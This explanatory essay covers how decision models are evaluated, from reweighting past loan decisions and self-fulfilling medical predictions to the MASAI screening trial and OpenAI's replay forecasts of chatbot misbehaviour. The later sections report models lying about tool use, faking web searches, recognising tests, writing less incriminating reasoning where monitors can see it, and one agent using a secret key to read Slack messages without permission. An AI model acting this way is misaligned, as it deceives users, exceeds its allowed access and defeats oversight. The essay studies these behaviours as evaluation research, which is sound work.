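Here xᵢ is the file of applicant i, aᵢ is the decision the organisation took, and rᵢ is the result, such as a profit. new(a | x) and old(a | x) are the probabilities of decision a on file x under the new and old rules. If the old rule approved one applicant in five of a certain type and the new rule would approve them all, each approved applicant counts five times, to represent herself and four similar applicants who were rejected at random.

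Suppose a small lender has 1,000 applicants, earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 400 on each default. It used to approve applicants by lottery, with better odds for those with regular incomes, and it wants to know what it would have earned by approving everyone.

| | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of approval under the old rule | 90% | 20% |
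| Loans repaid | 684 | 30 |
| Loans in default | 36 | 10 |
| Profit | 54,000 | −1,000 |
| Weight | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted profit | 60,000 | −5,000 |

The weighted profits total 55,000, or 55 per applicant, compared with 53 under the old rule. A plain average of the 760 loans would have given about 70, because so few of them went to people with irregular incomes.

The method is right on average, but here its result depends heavily on 40 loans. If one more of them had defaulted, the new rule would have had no advantage, with both rules at 52.5.

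The weighting fails completely if the old rule never approved anyone with an irregular income, since the weight would be one divided by zero. The lender might not notice, because a program calculates weights only for decisions that appear in the records. It would find no loans to these 200 people, count the profit on them as zero, and report 60 per applicant.

Loan officers don't approve applicants at random, so the applicants who got loans may differ from those who didn't. An analyst can try to correct for this by estimating each applicant's chance of approval from past decisions and giving extra weight to loans that were unlikely to be approved, but the estimate will mislead her if the officers acted on information that isn't in the file. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for a biased sample often don't work even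 when the file is complete. One reason is that when all the officers reject a certain kind of applicant, the record has no loans to such applicants that could be given extra weight.

The lender can instead obtain the missing outcomes by lending to some of the applicants its officers would refuse. Of the next 1,000 applicants whom the officers would refuse but the model would accept, it could pick 200 at random and lend to them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the repayment rate of all 1,000 would be within about 10 points of the rate among those 200. Those 1,000 would make up a tenth of the model's approvals, so they would add only about 1 point of uncertainty either way to the overall repayment rate. The 200 loans would therefore narrow the range for that rate from ten points to about two. If 150 of the 200 repaid, the experiment would cost the lender 5,000 at the small lender's rates of profit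 and loss.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender also uses predicted risk to set interest rates, and a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues studied predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which they called *performative prediction*. Unlike the effects of a rise in unemployment, these effects on borrowers occur because the lender uses a model. Applicants may react to the model as well. For example, taxi drivers who learn that it looks at the last three months' income will apply at the end of the busy season.

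Let D(θ) be the population of cases that arises when the lender uses a model with settings θ. A historical test measures the model's error on cases that arose under an earlier way of deciding, but once the lender uses the model, the error that matters is its error on D(θ). If the lender keeps retraining on its latest loans, it may reach a *stable point*, where the model with the lowest error on D(θ) is the one already in use.

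A model's predictions can become stable and accurate while the decisions based on them still cause harm. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point of defaults. A model trained on years when rates were low predicts that 10% will default, so the lender raises the rate and 15% default. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual figures converge at 20%. A test on recent loans would then find the model perfectly calibrated for this group, even though half of the defaults result from the interest rates the lender set using its predictions.

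Retraining settles in this example because each predicted point adds less than one point of defaults. If it added more, the predictions would climb with every round. Perdomo and colleagues worked out general conditions for retraining to settle, which roughly require the model's influence to be small. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to strong influence. If some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as how secure a borrower's job is, retraining with a suitable restraint on the model's settings converges to the direction of that part. These results support the stability of retraining, but they don't imply that borrowers end up better off.

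### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can harm patients without its score falling, even if the hospital keeps checking it in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical case. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will survive another six months. It then reserves radiotherapy for the patients the model expects to survive, who have slow-growing tumours.

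But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing from it and has stopped treating those who would benefit. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might look like this.

| | Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
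| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months. The AUC rises because the two groups now differ more, so patients are easier to rank by their chance of survival.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and the hospital gives it only to patients with good prospects, the AUC cannot fall. But a rise doesn't always mean harm. If the hospital had treated no one before, the AUC would rise because the newly treated patients were living longer. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing whom the hospital used to treat.

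The error in the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have been easier to detect, because the model's AUC would have fallen once those patients lost their extra care.

In the radiotherapy case, the model is "accurate" only in the sense that it ranks patients well. Its calibration gets worse, because it still predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, when only 20% do. Calibration is not a simple test of success either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either the hospital treats patients as it did before, or treatment has no effect on the patients whose treatment changed. A useful model will therefore often become miscalibrated, because patients it marks as high-risk get help and survive.

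The results come from proofs and simulations, so they show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. The simulations produced harm without extreme treatment effects, though, and doctors do make treatment decisions this way. For instance, they use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for plans that would monitor mainly how well medical models predict.

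### What a randomised trial adds

They recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which a hospital randomly chooses which doctors get the model and then compares the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing patients before and after the model's introduction is weaker, because a new drug or a bad winter could explain the difference. In a trial, such changes would affect both groups. The trial's results also reflect how doctors respond to predictions, including when they ignore them.

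A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI did something similar, but randomised the women. Screening records have selective labels, because doctors normally take a biopsy only if the radiologists have called a woman back. If an AI system flags a spot on an old mammogram that the radiologists passed, the records may never show whether it was cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

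The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening misses and doctors later diagnose, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
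| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Nobody could have learned this from the AI's score on old images, because the saving depends on how the clinic divides the work.

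Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did.

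The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 in both groups, finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed the woman, so part of the rise could reflect overdiagnosis. The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues likewise found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, though neither finding rules out some overdiagnosis.

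In this case, cheaper studies without randomisation had already found the correct direction of the effect. The panel cites two, in which cancer detection rose by 17% and 18%.

### What trials cost and leave out

Trials need a lot of people when the outcome is rare. The rates in MASAI work out to only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. If AI really reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

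They also take time. Almost five years passed between MASAI's first enrolment and the final paper. If the lender gave the model to a random half of its officers, it would have to wait three years for its three-year loans to finish. Meanwhile, one group may be getting worse decisions. MASAI's researchers guarded against this with an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance but enough to suggest that detection had not dropped.

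By the time a trial's results arrive, the supplier may have replaced the product. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic that buys version 2.1 therefore relies on a trial of the older version and a comparison using historical data. The clinic's usual practice may also differ from the trial's, since many American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

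Even a perfect trial covers only the outcomes its researchers measured. The main outcome in the MASAI trial was interval cancers rather than deaths. The trial also does not show whether radiologists who work with AI for ten years become worse at reading mammograms without it.

Some effects appear only when many lenders adopt the same model. During a trial at one bank, an applicant whom the model refuses can still apply to another. If the second bank later adopts the model, it will refuse her too, but the trial data will not include anyone whom the model shut out of both banks.

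## Replaying past conversations through a new language model

A trial as long as MASAI would be of little use to a chatbot developer. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within about seven months, so each model's successor would have arrived long before such a trial ended. But a chatbot developer has a huge number of recorded conversations, which it can replay through the next model to forecast how it will behave. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*.

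Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after three releases. Their study is probably the most direct recent test of whether past inputs can predict a new language model's behaviour. But it was done by a developer on its own models with private data, and no outside group appears to have replicated it.

### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asked an older model to look up today's mortgage rates and work out a monthly payment. In the replay, the new model answers the same message, and another language model grades the answer. The researchers pick the messages at random, so the replies reflect ordinary use. Before the grading, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then finalise the grading instructions for every kind on the list and keep them unchanged after the release,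 so they can compare the forecast rate of misbehaviour with the rate in real use.

If the grader finds K bad replies among N, the forecast rate is (K + ½) / (N + 1). The added half prevents a forecast of zero. With no bad replies among 100,000, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 from each of the first three models and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anything from OpenAI staff, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, or software that connects to the models directly. A bank that runs the model inside its own software therefore can't assume that the forecasts apply to its customers.

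The grader looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have that error. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

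| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. But for the last three behaviours, the replay predicted rates well below the old ones, and the actual rates rose.

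The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The researchers had registered a rule for comparing the two methods:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of bad replies among N real replies after the release. A lower score means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The replay scored better than the old rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, largely because of fabricated facts and calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the median error calculated from the published rates is about 1.5 for both methods.

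The replay did better when behaviour had changed more. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably point out that large changes matter most to a developer. However, the developer learns which rates have changed only after the release. Before then, it has only the forecasts. Eight of those implied a change from GPT-5.2's rate in use by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of those eight cases the rate moved in the opposite direction.

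### What the 92% refers to

In the study's best-known result, the replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, or in 12 of 13 cases, as the chart in Williams and colleagues shows. The cases come from three changes of model and nine kinds of harmful content, and include only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%, even if the cases are independent.

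The replay was compared with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models had responded badly. These prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of the 13 large changes, or 54%. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not rank the models. When small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

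Predicting a direction is also easier than predicting a rate. The direction comes from comparing the new model's replay with the old model's, so a fault that affects both replays equally cancels out.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the replay software and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Both sets were therefore blinded, but a developer deciding in early March whether to release the model would have had only the first set, which did not significantly outperform either alternative.

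After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the replay. The final forecasts still scored better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team says this result should no longer count as confirmatory.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference between the rates in that replay and the rates in real use can't come from older conversations, so it mostly reflects how the replay was set up.

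The largest errors came from the replay set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the replay ran the model through different software from the live service, a mismatch the team has since fixed. The results are encouraging for the idea that last month's conversations are a fair guide to next month's, at least between models as similar as these.

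But conversations change over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better.

The replay also turned up an unexpected behaviour, which the researchers call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers' audit of replayed conversations would have found this before the release, but they ran it afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, and they give no other example. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, so a replay may reveal a behaviour but still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common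 it will be.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is being tested. A credit formula processes a test application like any other, but a language model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some tests.

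Standard tests are easy to recognise because they often contain exam-style questions or requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain few such clues because they start from messages that real users wrote for their own purposes.

To measure the difference, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test.

| Source of the conversation | Share that GPT-5.2 judged to be a test |
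|---|---|
| Live use | 5.4% |
| Replay | 5.1% |
| Standard tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The live conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In 0.12% of live conversations, the model discussed how someone might grade or oversee it, compared with 0.84% to 76% across groups of standard tests. It explicitly mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 0.018% of live conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

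This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 rarely noticed it was in a replay, but weaker evidence that it never behaved differently, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A reply to the forum version of Williams and colleagues suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens more often in real use than in a replay without simulated tools. The replay may therefore look natural partly because it leaves these events out.

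### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may have run hundreds of commands during one task, and each result depended on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the result of each command.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With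 everything available, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this same kind of judge, so a different judge might do better. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 produced misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones, but for GPT-5.5 the study reports only forecasts, not the actual rates. It therefore shows that the simulation is realistic, but not yet that it can predict a new agent's behaviour.

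OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring program flagged 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

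The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be luck, but its meaning is less certain. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested didn't reduce Astra's advantage. The monitor's reliance on the models' written reasoning to judge misbehaviour is a harder problem, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to Astra's misbehaviour being harder to see. OpenAI treats the result as one signal about internal use and does not present it as a direct measure of safety for the public.

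### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through three of their models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

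These averages hide big differences between behaviours. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is understandable, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

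Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. They admit that GPT-5.4 may have been "marking its own homework". A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Their ranking nearly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or that both methods mostly measure everyday faults.

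An outsider can run a WildChat replay, but checking its forecasts requires the rates in real use, which only OpenAI can measure. OpenAI has begun giving outsiders some access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations by staff working at OpenAI's offices. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this and three similar agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. Such a review could check the forecasts, but neither account mentions a plan to do so.

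### What a replay leaves out

A replay ends after one reply, so the user can't react to it. If the new model is more flattering than the old one, for example, a user might confide in it more and come to depend on it over several weeks. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of replies that encourage emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 32.1. Nobody has shown that users' reactions explain this gap. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but simulated users may not react as real ones would.

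Like any test of limited size, a replay is likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, yet it would happen about ten times in 100 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards, much as off-policy evaluation reweights old decisions.

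That would still not help with uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can manage bank accounts and the old one couldn't, the old conversations contain no requests to move money. The four models in the study were similar enough for old conversations to remain useful, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a big jump in capability. OpenAI still uses deliberately difficult tests alongside replays, both for this reason and to look for rare failures.

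A forecast rate also doesn't explain any particular reply. If GPT-5.4 invents a search result for the user who asked about mortgage rates, she can't work out why from the fact that this happens in about 200 of every 100,000 replies. Even a complete record of what a model did may not contain the reason. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes two runs of a program that diagnoses database faults. Both runs check the same component and get the same result, but one checks it as part of working through the whole system in order, and the other because of a clue in the error message.

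## What an average success rate says about one case

The lender's model predicts that the taxi driver will default. It was right about 95% of the borrowers in its test, but that figure is an average across all of them, and the loan officer can't conclude from that average alone that this prediction is 95% likely to be right.

That would be reasonable if she knew nothing about the application except that it came at random from the same pool as the tested loans. If she bet at odds of 19 to 1 that the model was right about each of many unopened files from that pool, she would roughly break even. But she has seen that this applicant's income is irregular, and the model was right about only half of such borrowers in the test.

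### Which group to count

If the test records also include each borrower's occupation and experience, she could narrow the group further by looking for people more and more like the taxi driver.

| Tested borrowers | Number | Model was right about | Margin (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 95% | ±1.4 points |
| Irregular income | 200 | 50% | ±10 points |
| Taxi drivers | 40 | 65% | ±21 points |
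| Taxi drivers with over ten years' experience | 8 | 38% | ±48 points |
| The same, with a mortgage | 0 | No figure | None |

Narrowing the group makes it more relevant to the person, but its success rate becomes less certain as fewer people remain, until the group is empty. The *reference class problem* is that a person belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the rates alone don't determine which group to use.

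The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised choosing the narrowest group with reliable data. That rules out the 95%, but the loan officer still has to decide whether data on 40 borrowers is reliable. The advice also doesn't help when two groups overlap and neither contains the other, as with taxi drivers and people with mortgages.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem arise for other interpretations of probability, not only for the view that probabilities are frequencies. If the loan officer treats the probability as her own degree of belief, for example, she still has to decide which facts about the applicant should guide that belief.

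In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks what it could mean to speak of "the risk" that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer can use the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but a different choice of characteristics gives a different rate. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle on one value as the insurer added more detail, and such evidence would be hard to find because the matching group eventually shrinks to Sam alone.

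We also can't tell from a group's outcomes how risk varies within the group. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) explains that a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. If 50 of 100 borrowers default, each may have had a 50% risk, or half may have been certain to default and the other half certain to repay. The records would look the same either way, because each loan has only one outcome.

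### Calibrated but uninformative

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no, so testers can check their calibration, meaning whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose the lender turns its model's predictions into probabilities of default. In the test, 4% of the borrowers predicted to repay defaulted, as did 86% of those predicted to default, so the lender uses those two figures as the probabilities. The table compares this model with two imaginary ones on the same 10,000 loans. The last column gives each model's average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0.

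| Model | Probability of default it gives | Calibrated? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all | 12.2% for everyone | Yes | 0.107 |
| The lender's model | 4% or 86% | Yes | 0.047 |
| Perfect foresight | 0% or 100% | Yes | 0 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between applicants, because it gives the taxi driver the same 12.2% as a judge with no debts.

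Checking calibration within groups is more demanding than checking it overall. In Dawid's example, it rains every second day and a forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster is calibrated over the whole year but not on the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. The strictest version of this check covers every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information. Dawid shows that any two forecasters who use the same information and pass this check must agree more and more closely in the long run.

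This comes close to defining a correct probability for each person, but the agreement holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of people and still pass. No forecasting method can guarantee a pass whatever happens. Dawid concludes that a forecaster with a good record on such tests deserves "some limited confidence" about an individual. The figure also depends on what the forecaster knows, so a lender that learns more about the taxi driver should expect it to change.

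The lender's model would fail if its forecasts were checked separately for each group of borrowers. Suppose it gave 1,000 borrowers an 86% probability of default. Of the 100 with irregular incomes, 50 defaulted, and of the other 900, 810 did. The forecast matches the overall default rate, but the rates within the two groups are 50% and 90%. The taxi driver's file would show 86%, although only half of the borrowers with irregular incomes and the same forecast defaulted.

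### Ranges that are right 90% of the time

*Conformal prediction* gives a range or a set of answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee of how often it contains the truth. Suppose the lender wants to predict applicants' average monthly income over the next year. The simplest version of the method, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe, works like this:

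1. The lender fits a model to some of its past borrowers and keeps another 999 aside.
2. It predicts the income of each of the 999 and records how far off each prediction was.
3. It sorts these errors and takes the 900th smallest. Say this is 400.
4. For a new applicant with a predicted income of 2,000, it reports a range of 1,600 to 2,400.

With n borrowers set aside and a permitted failure rate α, the lender ranks the borrowers' errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 999 borrowers and a 10% failure rate, this is the 900th. If the new applicant comes from the same pool, her error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking that includes it. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 900th smallest of the other 999. This holds even if the model is poor, although the ranges will then be wide.

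For a yes-or-no question, the same approach gives a set of answers, which might be "repay", "default" or both. If the set contains both, the loan officer knows that the model can't distinguish them at the required confidence level.

The 90% is still an average over applicants. If the ranges contained the true income of 91% of applicants with regular incomes but only 40% of those with irregular ones, they could be right 90% of the time overall. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

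Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that the guarantee can't hold for every kind of applicant separately without assumptions about the data, unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average. When characteristics such as income vary continuously, the data contain nobody exactly like the taxi driver, so the lender can't rule out that people exactly like her behave quite differently from everyone else.

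Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, one that covers every group above a certain size. Suppose the lender wants its ranges to be right for at least 90% of any group that makes up 2% or more of applicants. A crude way to do this is to make the ranges right for 99.8% of all applicants. Even if all the failures fell in a single group of 2%, they would affect only a tenth of its members. But the lender would have to use the 998th smallest error instead of the 900th, and the range might be too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this without further assumptions.

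The lender can do better if it names the groups in advance. For example, it could set aside 199 borrowers with irregular incomes and use the 180th smallest of their errors, which would make its ranges right for 90% of that group. Other methods add assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) mentions one that gets an approximate guarantee for individual cases by assuming that the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

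### Calibration for many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea of naming groups in advance to probabilities. A model is *multicalibrated* if it is approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list. The list can contain a great many overlapping groups, such as every combination of four facts in an application.

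Requiring a model to be calibrated for each group on a list is meant to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. A lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average chance of repaying. Its forecasts would be calibrated for the neighbourhood, but residents who were very likely to repay would lose out because their forecasts were too low. If the list includes a group made up of those residents, the model's average forecast for them must match their own repayment rate.

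Building such a model means finding a group on the list whose forecasts are wrong on average, correcting them, and repeating. The lender would find the 100 borrowers with irregular incomes and an 86% forecast, and lower their forecast to 50%. Their average squared error would fall from 0.38 to 0.25. Each correction reduces the overall error, so the lender needn't give up accuracy to protect the groups. The process must also end, because the error can't fall below zero.

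The list can't include every possible group. One possible group is "everyone who will repay", and a model calibrated for it would have to predict perfectly. The groups also can't be too small, because the lender needs enough cases in each to estimate a rate. Multicalibration therefore can't guarantee that the taxi driver's figure is right for her individually, but it gives her more than an overall average does, because the figure has to be about right for people with irregular incomes, for taxi drivers and for any other listed group she belongs to.

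### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the lender had chosen another model with the same test score, and that model would have accepted the taxi driver. Her refusal would then depend on a choice that the score can't justify. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call the existence of such conflicts *predictive multiplicity*. They measure it in two ways, after setting how much less accurate than the best model a competing model may be:

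- *Ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organisation switched to a single competing model.

In the simplest example, four models each decide 75 of 100 cases correctly. Any two disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. There is no case on which all four agree, so the ambiguity is 100%.

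They then searched for competing models on data about 5,380 people whom the COMPAS tool had assessed for the risk of another arrest. Among models with an error rate within one percentage point of the best, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people, so the choice of model could change the prediction for a much larger share of African Americans.

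These models were wrong roughly a third of the time, so they could disagree often. On a yes-or-no question, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the lender's model misclassifies 5% of borrowers and a competing model misclassifies 6%, they can disagree about at most 11%, which is still up to 1,100 of the 10,000 borrowers. Other competing models could disagree with the lender's model about different people.

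A quick search can miss most of this ambiguity. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of only 10% on the COMPAS data when they trained 1,100 models with standard software instead of searching all the simple models of the kind they studied. They also narrowed the competing models to those whose accuracy differed least between African Americans and others, but 102 were still practically tied.

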